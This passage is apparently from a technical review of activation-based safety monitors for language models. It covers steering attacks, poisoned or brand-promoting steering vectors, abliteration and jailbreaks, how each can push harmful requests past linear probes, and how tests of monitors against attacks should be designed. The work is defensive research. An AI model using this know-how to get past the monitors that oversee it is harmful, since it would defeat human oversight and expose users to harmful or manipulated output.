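Steering also helped attackers who used automated jailbreaks. One such attack succeeded on 77% of the harmful requests when Llama 2 was unsteered, 95% when it was steered with the compliance vector, and about 89% with the formatting vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but Xiong and colleagues tested them on only 50 requests, so the smallest improvement, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests.

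The probabilities that steered and unsteered models gave to each token of a reply differed most in the first few tokens, particularly for harmful requests. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with an answer, or with the opening bracket of a JSON object, usually continues it. A small change in the probabilities of the first few tokens can therefore change the whole reply.

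Before steering, a linear probe on the activations could separate harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy at every layer. Steering moved the activations of many harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of a late layer, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector, and 58.2% did so with the formatting vector.

Xiong and colleagues did not test a monitor, though their result suggests that steering could make one less reliable. They drew the boundary on a plot made with t-SNE, a method that compresses thousands of dimensions into two and can distort the distances between distant groups. A probe reading the full activation might still separate requests that overlap in the plot. The plot also compares steered harmful requests with unsteered harmless ones, so it cannot show whether the two groups would stay separate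 if the operator steered both.

The distinction matters because a fixed shift is fairly easy to correct. Adding αv changes a linear probe's score from w·h to w·h + α(w·v). In the toy model, the probe reads along w = (0.6, 0.8) with a threshold of 3.9, and the new request scores 5. Suppose an operator adds the vector (−2, 0) for an unrelated purpose. Every score at that layer falls by 1.2, including the scores of harmless requests. The new request now scores 3.8, so the probe misses it. If the operator also lowers the threshold by 1.2, to 2.7, the probe works exactly as before. If the vector had raised the scores instead, leaving the threshold at 3.9 would have caused extra false alarms.

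The formatting vector in this study is a harder case, because its strength depends on the activation. If u is the formatting direction, steering gives every activation the same component c along u:

h' = h + (c − h·u)u

A probe that reads along u would then give every request the same score, so no threshold could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the probe reads along another direction, it loses only the part of its score that came from u. Later layers complicate both cases because they process the altered activations non-linearly and may move harmful and harmless requests by different amounts.

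The operator controls both the steering and the monitor, so it can read activations before the layer where it steers, or retrain the probe on the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the layers involved change. It makes sense to retest the monitor then too, since a detection rate measured on the unsteered model may not apply to the steered one.

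### A vector from someone else

People already share steering vectors. *llama.cpp*, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can load one from a file, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) describe this practice in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* and acknowledge that it is still small compared with the sharing of models. Someone who uses a downloaded vector lets its supplier change the model's activations without access to the user's computer.

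In their threat model, the supplier publishes a vector with the example texts used to make it. The user can read the texts, recompute the vector to confirm that it matches, and use harmless requests to check that it has the advertised effect. None of these checks is enough if the supplier has tampered with the texts, because the user will recompute the same harmful vector.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested poisoned vectors on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four advertised purposes, including answering in Spanish and writing in lower case. With these vectors, the models gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of harmful requests. With honest vectors for the same purposes, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and purpose, and 25% in the eighth. In that eighth combination, even the honest vector barely did its advertised job, so a careful user would probably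 have rejected it anyway. On harmless requests, the poisoned vectors did their advertised jobs about as well as the honest ones.

Removing the refusal component from the poisoned vectors undid most of the damage, unlike in the audit by Li and colleagues. A user who cannot remove this component has reason to test a borrowed vector on harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

Even that test would not catch the attack in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026), by Yan, Wang and colleagues. The supplier's plugin makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, as promised, but it also makes the model promote a particular brand when users ask for shopping advice.

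Yan and colleagues first examined eight open-source steering tools. None used digital signatures or file hashes to verify what it loaded, and all let a plugin read and change activations at any layer. Four could run arbitrary code when loading a file, which would be a more serious problem than steering.

Yan and colleagues then tested malicious plugins on five models and six brands. With the plugin installed, the models refused 96% to 100% of harmful requests and mentioned the chosen brand in 62% to 100% of answers to neutral shopping questions. The researchers count every mention as a success, although the unmodified models often mentioned the same brands. For example, Qwen 7B mentioned Nike in 60% of answers without the plugin and 84% with it, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 9% to 96% for Mercedes.

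A harmfulness monitor could work perfectly and still raise no alarm here, because neither the shopping question nor the answer contains the kind of harm the monitor was trained to detect. A user worried about hidden manipulation would need to look for signs of the steering itself.

### A user who can only send prompts

Most people who use a commercial model can only send it text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a successful steering attack does not show what these users could achieve with the right prompt, because almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering.

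The intuition is that there are far fewer prompts than possible activations. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts, and finitely many once the model has a length limit. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. The space of possible activations is continuous, so prompts can reach only isolated points in it. Steering moves an activation off one of these points and is very unlikely to land it exactly on another.

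Counting alone does not rule out the coincidence, because a real steering vector is not random. It comes from the model's own activations, which also determine where the specks are. Mishra and colleagues deal with this by treating the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights, Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖steered activation for prompt A − ordinary activation for prompt B‖²

The activations match only where g is zero. If the model consists of sufficiently smooth functions, g is either zero for every possible set of weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct a set of weights for which g is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. For any given prompt, randomly drawn weights therefore produce a match with probability zero. The probability that they produce a match for at least one prompt is also zero, because there are only countably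 many prompts.

The proof covers random vectors and vectors made by subtracting averages, if each average uses at least two prompts. An attacker could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The model's feed-forward parts use smooth functions such as GELU. ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, does not qualify.
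- Training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and runs for a finite number of steps. Mishra and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that such training does not create matches.
- The steering adds a vector at every token. The theorems do not directly cover the removal of a component.
- The model calculates with exact real numbers. Actual computers round them, and a rounded activation can take only finitely many values.

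Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover heavy rounding (quantisation). They found the same pattern in experiments on one quantised model, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

The main experiments used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and 10 prompts for each of two kinds of steering. An algorithm that reconstructs prompts from activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers made it choose the nearest token each time, it usually recovered the original request, so the steered activations were still closer to that request than to any other the algorithm tried. This is mildly encouraging for monitors, since it suggests that steering did not erase what the user had asked.

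They also gave a model up to 64 examples of harmful questions with answers in its prompt. With enough examples, the model began to answer harmful requests, much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

Testing a model only with steering can lead people to greatly overestimate the risk from a prompt attack. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had trained to withstand changes to its activations. A simple prompt attack succeeded on none of the harmful requests, while steering succeeded on 91%. On the ordinary version of the model, the prompt attack succeeded on 93% and steering on 99%. The researchers checked answers for refusal phrases rather than judging whether they were harmful, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast in the hardened model is large.

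A successful steering attack therefore does not by itself show that a prompt could do the same. Nor does the theorem show that prompts are safe, because it rules out an exact match with a steered activation but not a close approximation. Prompts of limited length cannot come arbitrarily close to every activation, and how close they can get to a steered one is an empirical question that Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Their experiments found no close match, but they could search only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

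An attacker may not need a prompt that closely matches the effects of steering. A model can refuse or comply from many different internal states, which is why jailbreaks work without reproducing those effects. Evading a linear monitor requires even less similarity, because the monitor reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation to one score. A prompt that brings this score below the threshold evades the monitor, whatever the other components of the activation are. The generated string that Arditi and colleagues tested on Qwen 1.8B would have evaded a monitor of the refusal direction in this way.

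## How a test of monitor against attack is set up

An attacker who evades a monitor still has to get a harmful reply from the model. A direct test therefore runs the attack and the monitor on the same attempts and counts how often the attacker gets a harmful reply without setting off an alarm.

### Decisions to make before the attack

The tester first chooses one model, because a monitor's threshold may not carry over to another. In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on types of attack missing from its training data. It detected 78% of these attacks on models for which they had set its threshold, and 5% on models for which they had not. The tester also has to state what data trained the monitor, since a monitor trained on an attack can detect it more easily.

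The threshold should be chosen using only harmless prompts, because a tester who had seen the attack results could pick whichever threshold suited them. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) score a separate set of harmless prompts, put the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed, and keep it there for every attack. The resulting false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of harmless prompt used to choose the threshold. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set their detectors to block 1% of 805 general instructions and found that this rate did not carry over to other collections of harmless prompts.

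If attackers steer only their own requests, everyone else's requests reach the monitor unsteered, so the tester should set the monitor's threshold using unsteered harmless prompts. If an operator steers all traffic, the tester has to steer the harmless prompts too.

Last, the tester decides what access the attacker has. For a prompt attack, the tester states whether the attacker can see the model's weights or the monitor's scores. For steering, the tester also states which layers the attacker can change and which ones the monitor reads.

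### Counting harmful replies and alarms together

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and 80 of them produce harmful output. The monitor flags 60 of those 80 and misses the other 20, so the undetected success rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

Separate measurements of the attack and the monitor would not reveal this number. Here are two invented monitors facing the same 100 attempts:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
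|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts flagged | 60 of 80 | 45 of 80 |
| Failed attempts flagged | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All attempts flagged | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Undetected success rate | 20% | 35% |

Both monitors flag 65% of the attempts, but B wastes more of its alarms on attempts that had failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the chance that two safeguards fail on the same input. If we treat the model's own refusals as one safeguard and the monitor as the other, it becomes

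undetected success rate = p·m + ρ√(p(1 − p)·m(1 − m))

where p is the attack success rate, m is the share of all attempts that the monitor misses, and ρ is the correlation between success and being missed. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.35, multiplying the two gives 28%. For monitor A, ρ is about −0.42, which brings the result down to 20%. For monitor B it is about 0.37, which raises it to 35%. To know ρ, the tester needs both outcomes for every attempt.

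The same problem affects false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards one at a time and estimated from the results that all seven together would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%.

Aremu and colleagues mainly report a different figure, the share of harmful replies that the monitor misses. For monitor A this is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If another attack succeeded only 30 times and the monitor flagged 10 of the harmful replies, it would miss 67% of them, but the undetected success rate would still be 20%. Their tables label the share of missed replies "ASR", the usual abbreviation for attack success rate, so readers comparing papers can easily confuse the two.

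What happens after an alarm determines which figure matters more. If an attacker can keep trying without consequences, and each attempt has a 20% chance of producing an undetected harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply in ten independent attempts is 89%. In the threat model of Aremu and colleagues, the attacker wins if the monitor misses the first harmful reply and loses otherwise. Such an attacker would win 25% of the time against monitor A, however many attempts it took to get that reply.

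### Why AUROC misleads

AUROC is a popular summary because it does not depend on a threshold, but an operator has to choose one. AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, so the rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight.

Suppose a monitor scores two of 100 harmless prompts above every harmful prompt and the other 98 below every harmful prompt. Its AUROC is 0.98, which is high. But an operator who can accept only one false alarm has to set the threshold above the scores of all the harmful prompts, so the monitor detects none of them.

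Real monitors rarely fail this badly, though the gap can still be large. Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of fitting a direction, averaging the results over 12 models, with four existing safety classifiers:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Optimised direction, scored by angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |
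| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |

AUROC ranks the seven detectors correctly but understates the differences between them. ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 but missed about 70% of harmful prompts. It did even worse when the harmless prompts superficially resembled harmful requests, detecting between 14.5% and 30.5% of the harmful ones. Similarly, an ordinary activation probe in the study by Aremu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.95 on jailbreaks that used translation, but missed 62% of harmful replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

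The detection rates in the table are approximate. Llorente-Saguer's test set contained 750 harmless prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means seven or eight false alarms. For a monitor that raises seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.9%. Llorente-Saguer also used the test results to choose the threshold that gave 1%, whereas an operator would have to set a threshold beforehand, without knowing whether the rate would stay at 1%.

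### What 1% means in use

Suppose again that a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. With the best of the three probe results, 79.7% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor would catch about 80 of the harmful prompts and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 126 would be real.

Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful prompts would still raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, a monitor that caught 80 harmful prompts could raise only about 80 false alarms, a rate of 0.008%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets that standard, a tester would need to run it on about 37,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Guo and colleagues accept results at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% only if the test includes enough harmless prompts to measure it.

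### Attacks that ignore the monitor

Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it using the output of the monitor or of a similar one. Otherwise the attack is non-adaptive, even if the attacker revises the prompt after every refusal, because those revisions respond only to the model. By this definition, Arditi and colleagues used a non-adaptive attack when they removed the refusal direction.

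A non-adaptive test can show that a monitor still works against existing attacks. This is useful because many attackers will reuse published methods without knowing what monitor they face. But the results are a minimum estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. For a claim about adaptive attackers, Guo and colleagues would require the monitor to stay fixed while the attacker tries to evade it. They would also want separate figures for success against the model, success against the monitor and the extra effort that evasion takes.

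### Forty attacks on five models

Guo and colleagues ran an unusually broad non-adaptive test, applying 40 published attacks, five in each of eight categories, to five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The attacks include optimised prompts, long manipulative conversations, instructions hidden in documents, poisoned memory and backdoors in the model's weights. None steers activations while the model runs, so the test provides little direct evidence about steering.

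Guo and colleagues' monitor, MechAudit, takes the activations at the prompt's last token from every layer, compresses them, and applies two detectors. One is a set of 400 decision trees trained on known attacks. The other measures how far the activations are from those of harmless prompts, so it needs no examples of attacks. MechAudit raises an alarm if either detector does, so each is allowed half of the permitted false alarms. The researchers set the thresholds on several kinds of difficult harmless prompt, such as encoded text and discussions of security, and used the strictest threshold that any kind required.

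They then left each attack out of the training data in turn and tested MechAudit on it. On average, it detected 81.1% of these unfamiliar attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.70%. When they left out all five attacks in a category, it still detected 78.1%, so it does not depend much on having trained on similar attacks. The detection rate ranged from 69% for Llama-3.2-3B to 92% for GPT-OSS-20B. On the DeepSeek model, the false-alarm rate was 1.55%, above the 1% maximum that the design was supposed to guarantee.

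Several simpler monitors took the same test:

| Monitor | AUROC | Average detection rate | Lowest rate for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechAudit | 0.993 | 81.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear classifier on all layers | 0.992 | 90.7% | 0.5% |
| Text classifier, no activations | 0.989 | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Single-layer probe | 0.961 | 32.1% | 4.3% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise the last column because an attacker can choose whichever attack the monitor misses. MechAudit does best there, but its lowest rate is an average over the five models. It detected none of the attempts with one kind of backdoor on Qwen3-4B, and 4.5% of the attempts with another kind on two other models. The text classifier had the highest average detection rate without reading any activations, which suggests that most of these attacks can be recognised from the prompt. A high average detection rate in this test is therefore weak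 evidence that the activations were needed.

An alarm from MechAudit means the model has been exposed to an attack, whether or not the attack worked. The attacks succeeded in 18% to 49% of valid attempts, depending on the model. One backdoor method, BadEdit, succeeded in at most 1.4% of attempts on any model, but MechAudit flagged it about 80% of the time. When the team tried to predict from the activations which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was 0.512, barely better than guessing.

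Guo and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the exposure comes while the model reads the prompt and the outcome comes later. Timing may not be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a prompt carry information about refusal. Guo and colleagues based their prediction on summaries of how far each layer's activation had moved from that of a matching clean prompt, and they acknowledge that such summaries may discard useful information.

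The 81.1% figure therefore does not determine the undetected success rate. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed and the monitor flags 81 of the 100, anywhere from 0 to 19 successful attacks could go undetected.

### Who decides that a reply is harmful

Most tests produce too many replies for people to read, so another model decides which ones are harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked these automated judges against human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it called harmful were not. At those rates, it would report about 117 harmful replies for every 100 actual ones. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, so the same attack could look serious or almost ineffective depending on the judge.

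*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already classified as harmful. The sample therefore excludes obvious refusals, on which the judges would probably do better, and any harmful replies that the fifth judge missed. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful. The paper gives this share as 78%, apparently because two percentages were swapped.

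Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. One of the five attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly labeled one refusal in 1,000 as harmful, it would almost certainly record a success for this attack even if the model refused every time.

Judging errors can also make a monitor look worse than it is. In the example with 80 successes, suppose the judge wrongly counts another 10 refusals as harmful replies, and the monitor correctly flags none of them. The undetected success rate rises from 20% to 30%, although no more harmful material has got past the monitor.

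### Shortcuts in the data and small models

A monitor can score well by detecting something that accompanies harm in the test data. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from the prompts, which on its own distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.99. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their early-layer probe separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was probably detecting topic or style.

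Shortcuts like these are particularly misleading in tests of steering, because steering leaves the text of the request unchanged. A probe that relied on a full stop might keep flagging the same prompts after an attacker removed the refusal direction. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the model still represents harm, when the probe had only detected punctuation.

Matched test data can expose the problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as the output of a software tool. It compares each attack with a matched clean version, and also tests harmless instructions and prompts that only look like attacks. A probe that had learned to recognise the surrounding conversation would give both versions similar scores. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes on 13 collections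 of malicious prompts, leaving out one collection at a time and comparing it with a shared pool of harmless prompts. This prevents a probe from benefiting from a quirk found in only one collection, though one common to most of them could still help it.

The choice of model also limits the conclusions. Researchers need access to activations, so those outside the large AI companies mostly test small open models. Llorente-Saguer's main results come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, although AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above in one model family tested up to 9 billion parameters. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, as their main target. If a model resists almost every attack, too few attacks succeed to show what a monitor misses. But a model that is easy to attack may not behave like the better-protected models most people use.

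Errors in evaluation code can invalidate a whole comparison. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared several activation-based defences on the same models and attacks, but in an author's note dated November 2026, Mitra reports that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Mitra maintains that those results are not needed for the theoretical argument that a defence that acts only when activations look different from harmless ones cannot stop an attack that makes them look harmless. This argument is close to true by definition, but the paper no longer offers usable evidence on how easily a real attack can make activations look harmless.

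## Whether harm stays readable when refusal is removed

A monitor can still detect harm in a model that no longer refuses if the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. The evidence mostly supports this separation when steering or abliteration removes refusal, but it is weaker for jailbreaks that rewrite the request.

### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token and the refusal signal at the last template token have different effects. They computed a direction at each position and added each one to the model's activations on harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, at the most effective layer, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of the requests and the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. In Llama 2, the two directions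 had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Both directions cause refusals, so counting refusals cannot show that they work differently. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion test. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer to a harmful request is then the word that normally begins a helpful reply, while the correct answer to a harmless request is a word of refusal.

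| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The last row matters most for monitoring. An attacker would steer the model away from refusal to get a harmful answer, and the model still classified the request as harmful under that steering.

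The separation between harm and refusal is incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues steered harmless requests away from refusal, the model tended to answer "Certainly", although the requests were still harmless. The refusal direction may partly control whether the model produces an agreeable or a negative word, regardless of the question.

A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harmfulness direction to two models and counted how many of their judgements changed. The share was 33% in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but no Llama judgements changed in a stricter version that used a random direction of the same length as a control. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for the Llama models.

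Zhao and colleagues also removed refusal by training instead of steering. They fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, and it began to answer harmful requests it had not seen. Its harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. But Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation, so a refusal monitor might also have kept working after this attack.

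### Detection in abliterated models

Llorente-Saguer examined the same question using models that people had already abliterated and published. The study covers four model families, with three versions of each: a base model trained only to predict text, an instruction-tuned model that refuses harmful requests, and an abliterated copy of that model. The 12 main models have between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. For each, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested it on other prompts, including three collections not used in the fitting.

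The AUROC for each abliterated model was within 0.003 of that of its instruction-tuned counterpart. Across all 12 models it ranged from 0.970 to 0.991. The base models scored in this range without having been trained to refuse, so the activations that separate harmful from harmless requests evidently do not depend on that training.

A company that hosts a customer's abliterated model may not want to fit a new monitor to it. Llorente-Saguer found that a direction fitted on the instruction-tuned model lost at most 0.003 AUROC on the abliterated copy, although the best directions for the two models were 11° to 42° apart. Moving a direction from a base model to an instruction-tuned one was riskier, and in Gemma 3 it cut the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 75.1% to 17.5%. Instruction tuning can therefore move the harmfulness direction much further than abliteration does.

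AUROC makes the effect of abliteration look smaller than it is at a low false-alarm rate. The following detection rates can be worked out from Llorente-Saguer's results for directions made by subtracting averages, with a separate direction for each model:

| Model family | Instruction-tuned | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 82.7% | 70.2% |
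| Gemma 3 | 75.1% | 71.2% |

The detection rate was lower in the abliterated model in every comparison, by 4 to 13 percentage points, though the individual differences are uncertain because rates measured on this test set are approximate. The optimised direction's detection rate probably fell less. It detected an average of 81.3% of harmful prompts in the four instruction-tuned models and about 78.9% in the other eight models, four of which were abliterated.

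These are good results for a monitor that has to work on an abliterated model. Their main weakness is that the prompts were plain English requests, each sent on its own, with no jailbreaks. Most of the models were also very small.

### How much of the score survives

A short calculation shows why removing refusal can leave most of a harmfulness score in place. Suppose the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one is h = 10w, where w is the harmfulness direction. A probe that reads along w sees a gap of 10 between the two groups. If an attacker removes the refusal direction r from every activation, the gap becomes

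h' = 10w − 10(w·r)r

and the probe now sees

h'·w = 10 − 10(w·r)² = 10(1 − cos²θ)

where θ is the angle between w and r. The cosine is squared because the angle reduces the loss twice. Only part of the gap lies along r, and only part of what the attacker removes counted towards the probe's score.

Llorente-Saguer's all-token and last-token directions are 73° apart on average. At that angle, the cosine is 0.29 and the remaining gap is about 9.15. At 0°, no gap remains. Llorente-Saguer built the last-token direction the same way Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction, except that Llorente-Saguer did not select it for its effect on refusals.

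*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions in larger models, both in the request and in the first 32 tokens of the reply. The table shows the gap that would remain if an attacker removed the refusal direction measured in each case.

| Model and text | Measured by | Cosine | Gap left out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, request | Zhao and colleagues | 0.1 | 9.9 |
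| Llama-3.1-8B, reply, layer 27 | Chua and colleagues | 0.27 | 9.3 |
| Four small models, request (average) | Llorente-Saguer | 0.29 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, request | Llorente-Saguer | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reply, layer 27 | Chua and colleagues | 0.69 | 5.2 |

Based on these figures, a monitor that reads requests would keep at least four-fifths of its gap, but one that reads Qwen's replies at layer 27 would lose almost half. The layer also matters. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B overlapped most around layer 12 and separated in the late layers.

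A small reduction in the gap between the two groups' mean scores can noticeably lower a monitor's detection rate. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, shrinking the gap from 10 to 9.15 lowers the AUROC only from 0.991 to 0.984, but it lowers the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 84% to about 76%. The abliterated models showed the same pattern, with a nearly constant AUROC and a lower detection rate.

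Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from recorded activations of the four instruction-tuned models and fitted a new harmfulness direction to what was left. With the same removal at the same layer, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.02 for the method that takes the largest values across tokens, but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for the method that reads only the last template token. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the latter fell from 0.999 to 0.601.

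Before refusal was removed, the monitor that read the vulnerable position detected 90.8% of harmful prompts on average at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 81.3% for the monitor that used the largest values across tokens. An operator who tested them only without steering could therefore easily choose the one that steering damages more.

### What later layers can change

The calculation above assumes that the monitor reads an activation immediately after the attacker changes it. Any layers in between can increase or reduce the effect before it reaches the monitor.

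A later layer could increase the loss if it measures the refusal component of the activation, doubles it, and adds the result along w. Without an attack, the refusal component of 10w is 2.9, so this layer adds 5.8 and the monitor reads 15.8. If the attacker has removed r, the layer adds nothing and the monitor reads 9.15. The loss is 42%, compared with 8.5% without this layer, although the angle between w and r is the same. A layer could also reduce the loss by restoring some of what the attacker removed.

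A monitor that reads a late layer is more vulnerable in this way. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models, harmful prompts had almost no component along the harmfulness direction in roughly the first eight layers, and that this component then rose steadily with depth. Layers that an attacker may already have affected therefore produce much of what a late monitor reads.

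The abliterated models are a partial check on whether later layers need the refusal direction to represent harm, because all their layers ran without it. If later layers relied on it heavily, the AUROC should have fallen substantially, and it didn't.

Reblitz-Richardson's experiments show that removing the refusal direction can affect more than refusal, depending on the model. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, removing it lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left accuracy on moral judgements almost unchanged, at 73% instead of 75%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The accuracy figures are based on the models' own answers, not a monitor's scores, so they don't measure how well a probe would do.

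### Requests that a model marks as harmful and answers anyway

Abliteration is one way to break the link between recognising harm and refusing. Li and Harris (*SafeDepth*, 2026) found another while studying models that skip some layers to save computation. FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama 3 8B, gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests in one collection of jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the ordinary model.

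A linear probe at layer 16 still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had activations on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Li and Harris apparently measured this on the layer-skipping model, so the figure should not be taken as a rate for ordinary Llama 3. They don't report how many of the 200 prompts received harmful answers in total, or how many harmless prompts fell on the wrong side of the boundary. The result shows that a model can recognise many harmful requests without refusing them, but it does not give a detection rate.

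Li and Harris then changed one layer at a time. In six cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. FlexiDepth always runs its first 16 layers, so a monitor at layer 16 would give the same score whichever later layers the model skipped. A monitor that reads activations before the layer where an attacker steers has the same advantage.

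If a model can recognise harm without refusing, refusal presumably uses only some of the relevant information. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure how much with pairs of closely matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgements. The method copies part of one request's activations into the run on the other and measures how far the refusal signal and the moral-judgement signal each move. A value of 1 means that the signal moves as far as it would if all the activations were copied.

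The part copied was a set of directions that carry moral content, and Reblitz-Richardson gradually made the set larger. These are the results for 42 pairs in OLMo-3-7B:

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harmfulness direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, which matched or exceeded the effect of every larger set. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow cue of harm and only slightly on the model's wider moral information.

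This would be encouraging for monitors, because a probe could use information that refusal doesn't depend on and that an attack on refusal might leave intact. But nobody built such a probe in this study, and the result is less certain than it looks in the table. When all the moral directions were copied, the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects included zero. OLMo also refuses fairly rarely, even when a request is seriously harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on moral judgement, so its refusals and judgements seem to use much of the same information. This may be why removing refusal from Llama also impaired its judgements.

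### Jailbreaks that change the harmfulness reading

Unlike steering, a jailbreak changes the text of a request, which can change how the model represents it from the first layer on. Zhao and colleagues tested their Latent Guard, which reads harmfulness at the last instruction token, on jailbreaks that had succeeded. The table gives the share it flagged and its results for harmful requests the models had answered without a jailbreak.

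| Model | Added string of text | Prompt template | Persuasion | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

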